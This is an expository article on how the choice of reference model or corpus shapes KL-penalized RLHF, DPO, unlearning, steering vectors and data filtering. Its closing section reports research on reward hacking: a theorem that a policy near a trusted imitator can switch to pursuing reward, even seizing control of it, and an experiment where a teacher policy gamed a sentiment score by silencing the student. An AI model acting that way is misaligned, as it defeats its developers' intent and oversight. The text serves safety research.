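# How the Choice of Reference Distribution Shapes AI Alignment Methods

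## What a reference distribution is and where alignment methods use one

A reference distribution is the body of model outputs, texts or internal activity that a method for training or controlling a language model treats as normal and measures deviation from. The choice of reference can determine what a model loses. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used general encyclopedia text as the reference to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, but its accuracy on introductory virology questions fell to about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the encyclopedia text, which provided no signal about which virology to keep. A reference is misspecified when, as here, it differs from the behaviour its users meant to preserve, imitate or contrast with.

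Five kinds of method use this kind of comparison. KL penalties and direct preference optimization (DPO) keep a model close to a frozen model, usually an earlier version of itself, during training. Unlearning removes knowledge while limiting how much the model changes on a chosen set of texts. Steering vectors shift a model's activations away from their average on a contrasting set of examples. Data filters keep or discard training text based on how closely it resembles a corpus that somebody has judged good.

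### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For every prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution one token at a time. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Its support is the set of responses with probability above zero. A language model's support technically contains every possible response, because the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion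 will almost certainly not appear in a training run, so the support that matters in practice is much smaller.

Pretraining sets these probabilities first. Developers adjust the network's parameters to make each actual next token in an enormous corpus more probable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the corpus and the model. No term in this objective refers to the world, so when a later method treats the model as normal, high probability means that a passage is typical of the corpus, whether or not it is correct.

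A pretrained model continues the text it is given. Nathan Lambert gives an example in the RLHF Book, an online textbook on the later stages of training. When asked for the capital of France, such a model may continue with further questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer by training it on example prompts and responses, with the same next-token objective as pretraining.

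Preference training usually comes next. People or other AI models compare responses, and developers train a reward model to turn those judgments into a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this method, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

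The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the judgments behind it, and hard optimization tends to turn up responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, a frozen model whose response probabilities stay fixed throughout. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

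average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for deviating from the reference model. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but it keeps the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi list two newer preference methods, SimPO and ORPO, that don't use a reference model.

Other methods work inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long vectors of numbers called activations. Aboulalaâ describes the last of these vectors as compressing the whole context into a few thousand numbers, which the model uses to score every candidate for the next token. Changing the activations can therefore change what the model writes.

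Unlearning often works at this level. It needs two collections of text: a forget set, whose influence or knowledge the developer wants gone, and a retain set, on which the model should go on behaving as before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write the general objective, this time one to make as small as possible, as

forget loss + γ · retain loss

where γ weighs preservation against removal. In the method of Li and colleagues the forget loss pushes activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice in the subject. The retain loss is the squared distance between the activations of the changing model and those of the frozen original, averaged over the retain set. The reference here has two parts. The original model fixes what counts as normal, and the retain set fixes where that standard applies. On text unlike the retain set, no term in the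 loss directly resists change, and in the encyclopedia case virology lay in that unguarded region.

### KL divergence, in two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average log ratio of a response's probability under P to its probability under Q, taken over many responses drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

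Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a short answer and a long one. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%. After training, the policy gives the long answer 90% and the short one 10%. Then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Both figures are in nats because they use the natural logarithm. They differ because each averages over a different distribution's responses, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In preference training, researchers call KL(policy ‖ reference) the reverse direction and KL(reference ‖ policy) the forward direction.

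The difference grows when one model never gives an answer that the other does. If the policy stops giving the short answer entirely, the reverse divergence rises only to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward divergence goes to infinity. If instead the reference model never gives the long answer and the policy gives it half the time, the reverse divergence is infinite and the forward one is 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, states the general rule that forward KL puts an unlimited penalty on dropping anything the reference allows, whereas a response that the policy never gives contributes exactly zero to reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that forward KL penalizes the policy for assigning too little probability where the reference has support, and reverse KL discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference.

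So reverse KL penalizes a policy for producing responses that are rare under the reference, while forward KL penalizes it for neglecting responses that are common there. The standard penalty uses reverse KL, which suits a developer worried that reinforcement learning will produce bizarre text. Reverse KL is also convenient to estimate because training already generates responses from the policy, so the developer only has to look up the probability of each one under both models. In the example, every long answer contributes ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, every short answer contributes −1.61, and the average over many samples approaches 0.37.

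The reverse penalty does little to protect variety. If a policy keeps only responses that make up a tenth of the reference model's probability, in their original proportions, and never gives any others, its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A large enough reward will outweigh that penalty. A tight limit on the divergence does protect variety, because by Pinsker's inequality no response's probability can change by more than the square root of half the divergence. That bound is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 43 points at 0.37 nats, where the policy in the example moved by 40.

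Experiments do not settle which direction is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the outputs more varied than mathematics needs. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a clear advantage for forward KL. Its reference was a rough construction derived from the current policy, and the paper's explanation is that reverse KL forced the model to imitate this reference even though it was not worth imitating. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known. If the second is right, the best direction depends partly on how reliable the reference is, which cannot be determined from the formula.

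### Staying close, moving away and sorting

The KL penalty, DPO and the retain set are all meant to keep the model close to a reference, but they compare different things. DPO compares log ratios, training the policy to make the log ratio for the preferred response exceed the one for the rejected response. In the example above, these ratios are 0.59 for the long answer and −1.61 for the short one. The reference can also be a dataset. InstructGPT's training objective included an added term that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining documents, because preference training had worsened the model's results on public language benchmarks.

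A steering vector uses its reference as something to move away from. Researchers collect responses that show some trait, flattery for instance, along with a contrast set of responses that do not. They average the activations over each collection and subtract:

steering vector = average on trait responses − average on contrast set

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes pushes it toward flattery, and subtracting one pushes it away. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 2) for flattering responses and (1, 2) for the contrast set, the vector is (2, 0). Its second entry is zero because both sets have the same average there. If the contrast responses were also shorter and their average was (1, 0), the vector would be (2, 2), and adding it might make the model's answers longer as well as more flattering.

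A data filter uses a reference to select the documents a model will train on. Developers typically train a classifier to distinguish a reference corpus, made up of texts they consider acceptable or high-quality, from unselected text. They then use it to score each candidate document and drop those below a threshold. The reference shapes what the model reads, and so what pretraining makes typical, without being compared to the model's own outputs. A model can also serve as the reference. Lambert describes a screen that flags training examples whose activations diverge from the base model's along the direction of an unwanted trait.

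One reference distribution can serve several of these uses. Li and colleagues compared their method with an older one, SCRUB, whose only reference is the frozen original model. SCRUB increases the KL divergence between the original model and the model being trained on the forget set, and reduces it on the retain set.

### Checkpoints, targets and baselines

Three other things are easy to confuse with a reference. The first is the starting checkpoint, the parameters from which training begins. The two are often the same in preference training. In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, the DPO reference is by default a frozen copy of the initial model, according to the documentation page *dpo trainer*. But Lambert points out that the reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average as its reference.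 A run can also have a starting checkpoint and no reference. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that this is becoming common in training for long tasks with tools, citing GLM-5, whose developers removed the KL penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3, which have no reference policy.

A training target is a distribution that developers want the model to match. In SFT, the target is the distribution of example responses. In distillation, where one model learns from another, it is the teacher's output distribution. The reference model in a KL penalty is not a training target, because a policy that matched it exactly would have learned nothing from the reward. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

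An evaluation baseline is used to compare results and need not affect training. Li and colleagues reported GPT-4's scores beside those of their unlearned models, though GPT-4 had no part in the loss. They used their original model for both training and evaluation. Its activations on encyclopedia text constrained the training, and its test scores were the baseline for measuring how much performance had dropped afterwards. The test questions were not in the retain set, so the penalty could miss a decline in virology that was still visible in the test results. KL divergence can also be used only for measurement. Lambert shows a reinforcement learning run on the OLMo-2-7B model with β set to zero, in which the researchers logged the divergence from the reference model as it rose and fluctuated, without penalizing it.

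### The five methods side by side

| Method | What the reference is | How the method measures deviation | Who usually chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A frozen model, most often the SFT model | KL(policy ‖ reference), estimated on the policy's own responses | The team running the reinforcement learning |
| DPO | A frozen model, by default a copy of the initial one | Log ratio of policy to reference probability, for the preferred and the rejected response | The training software's default, unless the developer overrides it |
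| Unlearning with a retain set | The retain set, often with the original model's activations on it | Squared distance between activations, or prediction loss on the retain set | The researchers doing the unlearning, often from stock corpora |
| Steering vector | A contrast set | Difference between average activations | The researcher who names the trait, sometimes with prompts written by another model |
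| Data filtering | A reference corpus | A classifier's score for resemblance to the corpus | The team assembling the training data |

The last column does not show how much care goes into each choice, which varies widely. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often curate forget sets carefully but usually select retain sets "with greater flexibility", from knowledge-related or general-purpose text. For persona vectors, a kind of steering vector for character traits, the researcher may supply only the trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes the prompts that elicit the trait and the prompts that suppress it, so its output determines, for example, what counts as the opposite of flattery.

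## How a KL penalty passes on the reference model's preferences

The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty has an exact formula that includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor. If the reference model favours one answer over another, the trained model therefore inherits part of that preference, even when the reward model is perfect.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. The penalized objective is then

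J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Because r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution the objective becomes

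J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only at π*. If the network cannot represent π* exactly, maximizing the objective means finding the policy it can represent with the smallest reverse KL divergence from π*, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

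*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base policy, tilted exponentially by the reward. The tilt is easiest to see when comparing two responses, because Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

The trained model's odds of producing one response over another are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends on the reward difference and β. A large β keeps this factor close to one, so the reference model's odds barely change. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward can outweigh them.

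### The reference as a prior

Bayes' rule has the same form, since the odds after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the match is exact. If rewards are never positive, exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can represent a probability, such as the probability that a response is inoffensive. With the reference model as the prior, updating on the information that the response is inoffensive gives the reference probability times exp(r), divided by a constant. This is the optimal policy at β = 1. Other values of β change how much weight the evidence gets.

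On this reading, the penalty's purpose is to preserve a distribution. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, and that nobody would want a model that can produce only one text, however good. They concede in a footnote that users may care only about the single best output in translation or summarization, but a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

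They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. A misspecified reference makes the target itself wrong, so more compute or a better optimizer only brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

How much weight the prior should get is debatable. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, argues that staying close to existing data is principled for a model built to predict, because feedback then picks out a conditional distribution the model already contains. But a response can be typical of the training text without being the one most people want. Favoring typical responses helps when the reward model makes mistakes, because a high-scoring response that people almost never write is suspect. If the reward model already captures people's preferences correctly, the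 prior can only distort them. The Bayesian view doesn't determine where a given training run falls between these cases, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives limited guidance on choosing settings.

### A perfect reward model and a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model captures this perfectly. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer A is

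exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

A share of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so A's reward exceeds B's by ln(7/3), about 0.85. At β = 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 7/3.

If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, as it should. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the odds of A become 9 × 7/3 = 21, a probability of about 95%. If it gives B 80% of the time, the odds of A become 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12, a probability of about 37%. The trained model then usually gives the answer that most people like less, although the reward contains no error.

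| Reference model's share for A | Trained share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |

Weakening the penalty corrects the reversal in the bottom row. A's share rises to 58% at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it reaches 99.9%, and the model almost never produces B, which 30% of people prefer. A β of about 0.38 would match the 70% who prefer A. That doesn't help much in practice, because each prompt would need its own value and developers normally set one β for a whole training run. With the 90/10 reference, no β gives 70%, because a very strong penalty leaves A at 90% and every weaker one pushes it higher.

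*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this analysis and calls the distortion algorithmic bias. It argues that exact shares matter because people use models to make decisions. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. The paper asks for the model's shares to match people's only where no single answer is correct. On a factual question, a developer would rather the model give the right answer every time than give it in proportion to how many people know it.

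They also suggest that stopping training early can reduce the bias somewhat. In the example, whether it does depends on the direction of the reference model's error. At β = 1, a policy that starts from the 90/10 reference moves from 90% toward 95%, so stopping early leaves it closer to 70%. A policy that starts from the 20/80 reference moves from 20% toward 37%, so stopping early leaves it further from 70%. The effect of early stopping matters because, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance. The formula gives the policy that training converges toward, but real runs may stop well before reaching it.

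### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability and the trained model does too, no matter what share of people prefer it. They also apply the term to small β. At β = 0.1, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and more than 70% of people prefer one of them, the trained model gives that answer a probability of over 99%.

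Raheja and Pochhi also use the term "preference collapse", but for what happens without a KL penalty, when the policy settles on the single highest-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues prove that result too, but give it as the reason for having a penalty. A KL penalty therefore protects against preference collapse in Raheja and Pochhi's sense, but causes it in the original sense when the reference is lopsided.

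Real reference models usually give one response far more probability than another. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt in their dataset and computed one response's share of the pair's combined probability under the reference model. For both models they tested, the share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length is partly responsible, because every added token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens is almost 200 times less probable than one of 50.

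The measurement compares two particular strings of text, but a model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, which weakens the link between the measurement and the worry about minority opinions. A reference model could assign one long argument for tea a far lower probability than one short argument for coffee and still recommend tea half the time. To show that an opinion had collapsed, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

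### Changing the divergence

Replacing reverse KL with another measure does not remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues consider all f-divergences, which compare two distributions through a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities and include both directions of KL. For each one, the optimal policy is still the reference probability multiplied by some function of the reward. They add that the bias is worse in one respect with f-divergences other than reverse KL, because an even reference and β = 1 no longer guarantee the right shares.

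Forward KL gives a concrete comparison. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives its optimum as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · β / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the 70/30 example with the 20/80 reference and β = 1, this gives A about 40%, so the majority is still reversed. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 91%, where reverse KL gave 99.9%. Forward KL therefore keeps far more of the minority under a weak penalty, though it does not keep it at any price. The paper proves that a large enough reward gap, relative to β, drives nearly all the probability onto one option here as well. To push A to 99% from the same reference, the gap must be about 80 times β under forward KL and about 6 times β under reverse KL.

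These numbers help reconcile later findings that seem to conflict. When models are trained on problems with checkable answers, they commonly get better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it within many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute this to the field's reliance on reverse KL and conclude that choosing a better divergence is a powerful way to keep models diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that naively using either direction of KL fails, and propose a modified objective that works with both. The choice of divergence affects how quickly variety disappears, but the optimum still depends on the reference.

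### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the reference model from the penalty. They derive the new penalty by requiring the trained model's shares to equal the reward model's, which gives a differential equation. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the solution is to add −ln π(y) to the reward. The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. The optimal policy is then exp(r(y)) divided by its sum over all responses, so in the example A gets 70% whatever probability the reference model gave it.

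Xiao and colleagues note that this preference-matching regularizer is equivalent to a KL penalty at β = 1 with a uniform reference, which gives every possible string of tokens the same probability. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta with a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, almost all of them gibberish that no reward model has learned to score. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with this regularizer, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is per token, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. On Meta's larger Llama-2-7B the gap was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48, but some samples degenerated into repeating a single word.

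So Xiao and colleagues brought the reference model back in a smaller role. The conditional version gives the entropy bonus to responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold α, and applies an ordinary KL penalty to the rest. The reference model determines which responses count as natural language but doesn't affect how the policy divides probability among those that pass. Xiao and colleagues admit that this test of naturalness is somewhat arbitrary.

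They trained both models on a public dataset of 112,000 human comparisons and tested them on 12,500 more. For each test prompt they sampled two responses and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preference and the reward model's. Zero would be a perfect match. At β = 1, the value their theory assumes, the best conditional settings compare with the standard penalty as follows:

| Model and penalty | Mismatch with reward model | Average length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
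|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional (α = 0.3) | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard KL | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional (α = 0.5) | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |

The mismatch fell by 29% on Llama and by about a quarter on OPT. The paper's headline figure of 41% for OPT comes from runs at β = 0.1. In every case, much of the mismatch remained. Responses also more than doubled in length and entropy fell, which is awkward for a method meant to protect variety. The experiments measure agreement with a reward model, so they test whether the mathematics carries over to real training, not whether people would find their preferences better represented.

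### Ties and weak penalties

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, however small β is. For example, if a reward model gives the same score to two styles of equally good code, the reference model's odds determine how often the policy uses each. Dymetman works this out for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. In his example, there are five possible answers, and the reference model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy's probabilities for these three approach 20%, 44% and 36%, in the same ratio as before, while those for the wrong answers approach zero.

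In practice, training often produces a narrower distribution than the ideal one. Dymetman's explanation is that a network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training ends up with an imperfect approximation. In his example, one candidate is right 93% of the time and gives its correct answers in the reference model's proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.06, the penalized objective scores the second candidate higher, because its gain in accuracy outweighs the added penalty for being less varied.

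GX-Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that both directions of KL tend to specify an already concentrated target when correct answers have equal rewards and the penalty is weak, settings they describe as common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty merely opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that training without a penalty leads to probabilities in proportion to reward. Adding a KL penalty blends those probabilities with the reference model's, in a mix set by β, so the policy still takes on some of the reference's preferences.

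### References that have lost rare behaviour

Developers often distil a large model into a small one before preference training, because the small model is cheaper to train and is the one they intend to release. Distillation tends to remove rare behaviours. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this makes the distilled model a poor reference. A policy held close to it will seldom produce the missing behaviours, so the reward model can seldom reward them. When one does appear, the KL penalty is severe. If the policy has raised a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the penalty for that response is β ln(100,000), or about 11.5β.

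Their first experiment uses points on a plane, drawn from eight clusters, instead of text. They fitted a six-cluster model to the data and distilled it into models with four or three clusters. In one illustration, the average log probability that the model gave to real data fell from −2.01 to −2.96 after distillation. The plausibility of the model's own samples stayed at about −2.27, so a developer who checked only its output quality would have missed the drop. Before any preference training, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model.

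Cha and Cho then trained models toward one chosen cluster, with 20 random seeds per setting. Training the six-cluster model first and distilling it afterwards led to higher rewards and a closer match to the target than the reverse order. This held in nearly all settings, with DPO and with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms. Models distilled first did not catch up with longer training. It is hard to tell how much coverage a model must lose for this to happen, because the paper gives the distillation strength as 10 in one place and 1.25 in another.

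The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models from Hugging Face. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, trained a 360-million-parameter model on its output, and distilled that into a 135-million-parameter model. They then ran preference training at β = 0.7 against each of the two smaller models, averaging over three seeds. With reinforcement learning, preference training before distillation scored better than preference training after it on reward, fit to the target and coverage. With DPO, it scored better on reward and fit but slightly worse on coverage.

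These results support the advice to distil last better than they support the explanation for it. The two orders of training differ in the size of the model that receives the preference training as well as in the reference, and the larger model might have learned more against any reference. Training the same starting model against each reference would be a cleaner test. The language experiment also did not test whether training can bring back a rare behaviour that distillation had nearly removed, because it rewarded typical text. Cha and Cho defined the reward using another model distilled from the 360-million-parameter one, at a setting that concentrates it on the most common kinds of text.

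A rare behaviour can also become common again. Cha and Cho acknowledge that its probability is "rarely identically zero", and the optimal policy multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, the optimum does as well. This guarantee is weak, since the 0.1% left to answer B in the earlier example satisfies it, but it means that a large enough reward can always outweigh the reference's preference. Cha and Cho's rewards for text had a ceiling of about 8.5. At β = 0.7, a reward gap of that size multiplies the odds by roughly 180,000, enough to make a response as likely as an unrewarded one that was 180,000 times more likely under the reference.

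Finding the response is the harder part. Cha and Cho's DPO runs on language models generated 128 responses in each of 2,000 rounds, or 256,000 in all. A behaviour that occurs in one response in a million would probably never have come up.

### A pretrained or a fine-tuned reference

The formula also implies that the choice between a pretrained model and an SFT model as the reference affects which preferences are passed on. Korbak and colleagues describe the pretrained model as the prior. According to Cha and Cho, preference training almost always uses the initial SFT model as the reference, including in large deployments such as InstructGPT and Claude.

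A pretrained reference reproduces patterns from its corpus, including some that developers want to train away. Suppose that, when asked a question, it answers 5% of the time and otherwise continues with more questions. To get answers 99% of the time at β = 1, the reward for answering must exceed the reward for not answering by about 7.5. An SFT reference that already answers 99% of the time needs no reward difference, so the reward can instead be used to influence which answer the model gives.

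The drawback of using an SFT model as the reference is that its preferences come partly from whoever wrote the example responses. Those examples contain far less text than a pretraining corpus. If they all took the same tone or avoided the same subjects, the penalty would discourage the policy from changing that tone or discussing those subjects. By Cha and Cho's reasoning, a pretrained reference should be safer for behaviour that the examples left out. Neither they nor Xiao and colleagues tested this. Xiao and colleagues describe the reference as "the pretrained or SFT model" and point out that neither comes close to treating all valid answers equally.

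## Whether staying close to a trusted model keeps training safe

A policy's inheritance from its reference model is also the basis of a safety argument. If the reference model almost never does something harmful, a policy that stays close to it should rarely do it either, even when the reward model would score the harmful behaviour highly. The argument needs three premises:

- The reference model behaves acceptably.
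- A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model also behaves acceptably.
- The reference model is a good stand-in for the people whose behaviour developers trust.

How much protection a reference model gives in practice depends on the size of the divergence from it. A finite divergence completely rules out only acts that are impossible under the reference model, and language models never give an act a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model commits some harmful act in one response out of a million. A policy that differs from it only by committing that act more often can do so in 0.16% of responses at a divergence of 0.01 nats, 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats.

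### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an early explicit version of the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks actions from a trusted distribution by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than searching for the best action. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

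A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Its average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's average harm, and this holds even if nobody defines or measures harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but a hard search for the best-scoring apple might select the rotten one.

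This guarantee is stronger than a KL limit of the same size because it limits how much likelier each action can become, rather than only the average of the log ratios. With q = 0.1, an action that had a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution now has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. The quantilizer's KL divergence from that distribution is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but another policy that stays below 2.3 nats could take the same action about 20% of the time.

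The intuition behind staying close to a trusted model is that an agent must optimize harder to find a way to game its objective than to find the intended behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts this as the motivation but doubts that weaker optimization is worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, even where there is no danger. *Embedded Agency* raises the separate problem of where a trusted distribution would come from.

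### An imitator and the people it imitates

Developers cannot look up the probability that a trustworthy person would write a given response, so they usually train a language model to imitate human text and use that model as the reference. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that substituting an imitation for the trustworthy person breaks the safety argument.

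Their first point is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. If two towns each lie within a mile of a third, they lie within two miles of each other, but distributions offer no such assurance. Their counterexample has only two outcomes, acting and not acting. Suppose the trusted people never act, and both the imitator and the policy act 1% of the time. Then

KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0

KL(people ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.99) = 0.01

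KL(policy ‖ people) = ∞

The policy matches its reference exactly and the reference closely imitates people, yet the policy does something those people would never do. The same thing happens for any probability above zero. Imitation training makes only KL(people ‖ imitator) small, which barely penalizes the imitator for giving a little probability to things people never do.

A careful imitator also has reason to assign some probability to such acts. It has not seen its demonstrators in a new situation, so it cannot know that they would never do something there. Cohen and colleagues formalize this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that treats every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrators and initially gives shorter programs more weight. They show that any program that has predicted the demonstrators well can be modified to behave identically until some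 unprecedented event and pursue reward from then on. The original and modified programs fit all past data equally well, so no amount of it can distinguish them.

The variant needs extra code only to describe the event, the reward, a target score and a search procedure. If that takes n extra bits, the imitator gives such variants at least a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of its total weight. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event then has a divergence of at most n · ln 2 nats over its whole future, however long. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the divergence would be at most 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token over a million tokens.

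More training data helps surprisingly little. It makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex to describe, which raises n. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

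The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a flaw in it should cause concern as real systems become more careful. The proof also shows only that a high-reward policy exists close to the trusted model, not that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour from the agent, such as taking control of its own reward.

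### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, served as both the student and the reference model. DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positivity, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

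An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the policy found a high-scoring strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per conversation, an approach they describe as more robust than industry practice. They trained three policies with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

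With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and DistilBERT scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because Mixtral gave a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

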